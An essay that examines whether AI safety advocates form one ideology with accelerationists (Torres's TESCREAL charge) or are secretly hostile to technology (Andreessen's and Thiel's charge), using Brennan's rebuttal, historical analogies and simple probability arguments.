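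How much support for nuclear power shows also depends on the starting percentage. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a reply to critics, Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader guessed that the share among employees of technology companies was below 20%. If it is 20%, support for nuclear power raises the chance that someone is a transhumanist to 27%. If it is nearly everyone, that support can barely raise the chance further. Either way, the case depends on what people have written about the posthuman future, which is where Torres looks for evidence in most of the essays.

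### Who belongs in the bundle

Ozy Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses what people believe with the premises of the conversations they take part in. Brennan says that effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, but that Torres treats anyone who believes one part of the bundle as believing the rest.

Torres's 2023 definition was open to this objection because it counted anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". An effective altruist who regularly used LessWrong could qualify through those two communities alone, whatever she thought about posthumans.

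In a later reply, Torres calls Brennan's article a gross misunderstanding and says that Torres and Gebru have always treated the seven communities as distinct. Torres also narrows the definition, now requiring a TESCREAList to believe that people ought to create a new posthuman species, but allows that Gebru may see this differently. Torres wouldn't count some effective altruists as TESCREALists.

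This is a better definition because people can test it against what somebody has written, but it also means the charge applies to fewer people. Bernie Sanders has shown no wish to create posthumans, and Steve Bannon's colleague Joe Allen wrote a book against doing so. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence because they want humans to remain in charge as humans don't belong in the bundle either. The first premise is therefore true of many founders of the safety movement and of an unknown share of its present members. That share is probably falling each year as the movement recruits people who have never read Bostrom.

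### Whether both camps want the same future

Torres has good evidence for the second premise where the first holds. Verdon and MacAskill both warn that technological stagnation could be more dangerous than growth or could raise the risk of extinction. Verdon wants to spread "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and Elon Musk, who calls longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, uses the same phrase. Verdon also wants civilisation to capture the energy of a galaxy, and Ord, in an appendix to his book on existential risk, describes a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe.

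The two camps, however, want to maximise different things. Verdon treats using energy as the goal itself, while the longtermists Torres describes want to create as much value as possible, which might mean happy experiences. Torres argues that capturing energy may be the best way to create value, so the two goals could lead to the same outcome.

Verdon and Yudkowsky would disagree about a future in which an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with conscious machines that cared about nothing humans had ever cared about. By Torres's account, Verdon would accept this future, since he cares only that the machines are conscious and keep expanding. Yudkowsky would call it the catastrophe he has spent his career trying to prevent. Torres describes this as the only significant difference between the two men and calls their worldviews otherwise "identical twins". That description understates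 the difference, because they disagree about whether an outcome in which everyone alive dies is acceptable.

But Torres answers this too, citing a podcast on which Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky's condition still separates him from Verdon, because the machines in the example wouldn't meet it. The remark also shows that neither man thinks humans must survive in all circumstances. Most people would probably find both views appalling, and Torres is right that the public argument between doomers and accelerationists seldom mentions this.

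Accelerationists also disagree among themselves. Torres says Verdon thinks future life may be entirely technological. Andreessen's manifesto is mostly about human beings, whom he calls the "apex predator", and presents technology as a tool for them. Someone could share his hopes for cheap energy and long lives without wanting anything to replace humanity.

The camps differ more over markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds e/acc's faith in technology clearly problematic, and its faith that markets will guide technology well arguably more so. Torres thinks longtermists mostly share that faith in markets but suspend it for AI. The causes advocates support are more mixed. They include free-market causes such as repealing the Jones Act and loosening zoning rules, but Coefficient Giving also funds efforts to make governments more capable, and Scott Wiener's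 AI law began planning for a public computing cluster. Libertarians would be unlikely to back either project, and neither is an exception to free-market views made for the sake of AI safety.

### Whether the disagreement is only tactical

Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about what will happen if companies build superintelligence. This differs from a tactical disagreement, in which people want the same result but choose different ways to reach it. Similarly, two doctors can share all their values and both want a patient to recover, yet disagree about whether a pill is a cure or a poison.

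Brennan makes a similar point about Torres's disagreement with longtermists. Someone who thinks AI could drive humanity extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. In Brennan's view, the dispute is about facts and has almost nothing to do with philosophy.

Torres could drop the word "tactical" and say that the camps disagree about a fact but share an ideology because they share a goal. But most ideologies also include beliefs about how the world works. Marxists, for example, hope for a classless society and expect capitalism to produce the conditions for one. Someone who shared the hope but rejected the expectation would be a socialist but not a Marxist. Similarly, the belief that the next great invention will probably kill everyone seems too important to leave out of a description of someone's worldview.

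Both camps treat their disagreement over AI as important. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes accelerationism as an ideology that could pose a unique threat, because its followers might deliberately release dangerous AI agents. It cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful. Andreessen compares slowing AI to murder. The New Atlantis found that e/acc was clearer about its enemies than its aims, and that AI safety was one of its main enemies.

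Torres attributes this hostility to "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's term for the way similar groups exaggerate whatever separates them. That does happen, but the explanation could fit almost any behaviour. If the two camps were friendly, a critic could cite the friendship as proof that they were close. Their quarrel is therefore weak evidence that they are nearly the same.

Critics have a firmer argument from history, because people who feared superintelligence, or soon would, helped start the race to build it. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated mission was to speed up the arrival of AI. He later started a conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Torres says the summit helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get its first money from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn,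 a founder of two organisations that study existential risk, also invested early in DeepMind.

This history is also evidence that the disagreement is serious. Yudkowsky set out to build the technology he wanted most, decided it would kill everyone, and has campaigned against building it ever since. He still hopes somebody will build it one day, but if the treaty he proposes took effect, he might die before seeing the future he and the accelerationists both hope for.

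### Rival branches of one tradition

People who agree about the facts of this history can still disagree about whether it is the history of one ideology. The split among Russian Marxists is a useful comparison because it was also partly about timing. The Mensheviks and the Bolsheviks began in the same party, read the same books and wanted socialism. In 1917 most Mensheviks thought Russia was too undeveloped for it, but Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power and within a few years had suppressed the Mensheviks.

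The TESCREAL label helps explain why people in Silicon Valley were thinking about superintelligence when most of the world was not, but it is almost useless for predicting whether one of them will campaign for a pause in AI development or buy more chips to speed it up. Similarly, a historian explaining the origins of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks would have to start with Marxism, but knowing only that someone was a Marxist wouldn't have told anybody whether he would join the armed uprising in October 1917.

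According to Torres, Bostrom is a customer of the cryonics company Alcor, and Thiel has also signed up to be frozen in case he dies before superintelligence arrives. Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains so that someone can later upload them to a computer. Their interest in preserving their brains reveals a common background, but they don't share a policy on AI. Bostrom studies how AI might destroy humanity, Thiel attacks people who want to stop it, and Altman runs a company that is building it.

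Brennan prefers a comparison with liberal democracy. A medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. The peasant would be right, and the label "liberal democracy" would help him. But these shared beliefs would be a poor reason to tell voters that the two parties were the same. Brennan thinks Torres's best work points out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley have stopped noticing, while their worst treats everyone who shares those assumptions as a single dangerous group.

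The comparison may be too generous. It is reasonable for the two main American parties to share a belief in liberal democracy, because almost all Americans accept it, but most people have never agreed to a future of digital minds spread across the galaxy. Early Protestants offer a less flattering parallel. In 1529 Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg and agreed on 14 of 15 articles of faith. They parted as opponents because they could not agree on whether Christ was physically present in the bread and wine, which both considered essential. A Catholic bishop, who rejected much of what they had agreed on, still had good reason to count them both as Protestants.

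Torres's position resembles the bishop's. Someone who doesn't want a posthuman future may consider it secondary whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) draw on the same argument to ask whom AI safety is meant to save, and say that the humanity in these utopias leaves out Black and marginalised people. An advocate can't answer that by pointing to apartments in New York. Coefficient Giving's work on malaria vaccines and gene drives is a better answer, since malaria kills mostly young African children. But it is incomplete, because Ahmed et al. also ask whose injuries count when AI companies write their safety rules, and a funder can pay for vaccines while leaving that question to the companies.

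Outsiders also have a stake in who wins the quarrel. A Russian landowner in 1917 had reason to oppose both Marxist parties, since both wanted to take his estate, but it still mattered to him which one won. The Mensheviks would probably have let the elected Constituent Assembly do its work, while the Bolsheviks closed it after one day. Similarly, a long pause in AI development would give people who dislike the posthuman future decades to argue against it and, if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, would keep them alive during that time.

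Torres's policy views are closer to Yudkowsky's than Verdon's are. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI. This resembles the case for building only AI tools. Brennan says Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres's imaginary map of ideologies places Torres and Gebru far from both camps, but it is based on the futures people want. If it were based on what they think governments should do about AGI this year, the accelerationists would be far from the others.

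### Hostility to technology in disguise

Andreessen classifies the safety advocates very differently. In a passage of his manifesto quoted by 404 Media, he lists "existential risk" as an enemy alongside sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, trust and safety, risk management and de-growth. He says these enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

Andreessen's list has the same weakness as the TESCREAL acronym, because it treats people who share one opinion as if they shared the rest. The people he groups together disagree about growth. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and, as Brennan quotes them, for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". (Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant.) Coefficient Giving funds work on both growth and existential risk. The list describes Torres fairly well but Berger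 and Yudkowsky badly.

Here the record of support for other technologies is much better evidence. Suppose a person who fears AI has a 50% chance of disliking technology in general, and that 15% of people who dislike technology support nuclear power, compared with 60% of everyone else. These numbers are invented too. Because support is four times as common among people who don't dislike technology, learning that she supports nuclear power lowers the chance that she dislikes technology to 20%. Learning that she supports more housing hardly lowers it at all, since people who dislike technology also need somewhere to live.

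Many kinds of people support nuclear power, but people who distrust technology seldom do. Support for it is therefore weak evidence that someone is a transhumanist, but much stronger evidence that they aren't a Luddite.

In June 2025 Peter Thiel made a more colourful version of the charge. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, which newspapers later obtained, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

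This description is plainly wrong about Yudkowsky, and Thiel had reason to know that, because he had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute when it was trying to build superintelligence. It is also inaccurate about Thunberg, who said in 2022 that Germany would be making a mistake if it closed working nuclear plants and burned coal instead.

But Thiel also fears that people frightened of extinction will accept a world government that can stop anything it considers dangerous, and that it will never give up that power. Yudkowsky's views on nuclear reactors have no bearing on this prediction, because someone who supports every other technology could still campaign for a treaty that led to tyranny. Buterin has a similar fear about a single international project to build superintelligence. Advocates can answer Thiel only by showing how their treaty would limit the inspectors as well as the companies.

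Andreessen could defend his list in a similar way. Because he says his enemies are ideas, he doesn't need to show that anyone dislikes technology, only that the idea of existential risk, once officials adopt it, leads them to obstruct things that were never dangerous. That is possible, and the history of nuclear power gives him some support. But this is a claim about how governments behave, so he would have to stop describing a campaign "against life".

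### Whether both charges can be true

In their strong forms, the two charges can't both be true of the same person. Someone who wants to live for thousands of years among the stars, in a body she has designed herself, is not secretly hostile to technology. A critic who concludes from both charges that something must be wrong with safety advocates is treating incompatible accusations as if they supported each other.

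Both descriptions can be true of the movement because each fits different members. Yudkowsky wants a future that Andreessen would partly recognise, while Sanders distrusts several technologies besides AI. Each set of critics can therefore point to real people, but it is a mistake to treat those people as evidence about the others. Defenders make the same mistake when they answer a charge against the whole movement by describing Yudkowsky's support for nuclear reactors.

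A milder criticism could still apply to someone who supports other technologies. Yudkowsky could share the accelerationists' hopes for the far future and also exaggerate the danger of AI, just as other people once exaggerated the danger of nuclear reactors. This is roughly what Andrew Ng thinks about people who sincerely fear extinction. Support for other technologies can't refute this criticism, because only evidence about AI can show that someone is right about its danger.

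Both charges can also be wrong. Jeff Kaufman, who likes most other technology, fears that AI will make pandemics and mass surveillance easier. A person could have those fears without wanting to become posthuman or disliking machines. If Kaufman is mistaken, he is mistaken about how likely those harms are, and neither Torres's map nor Andreessen's list would help anyone estimate that.
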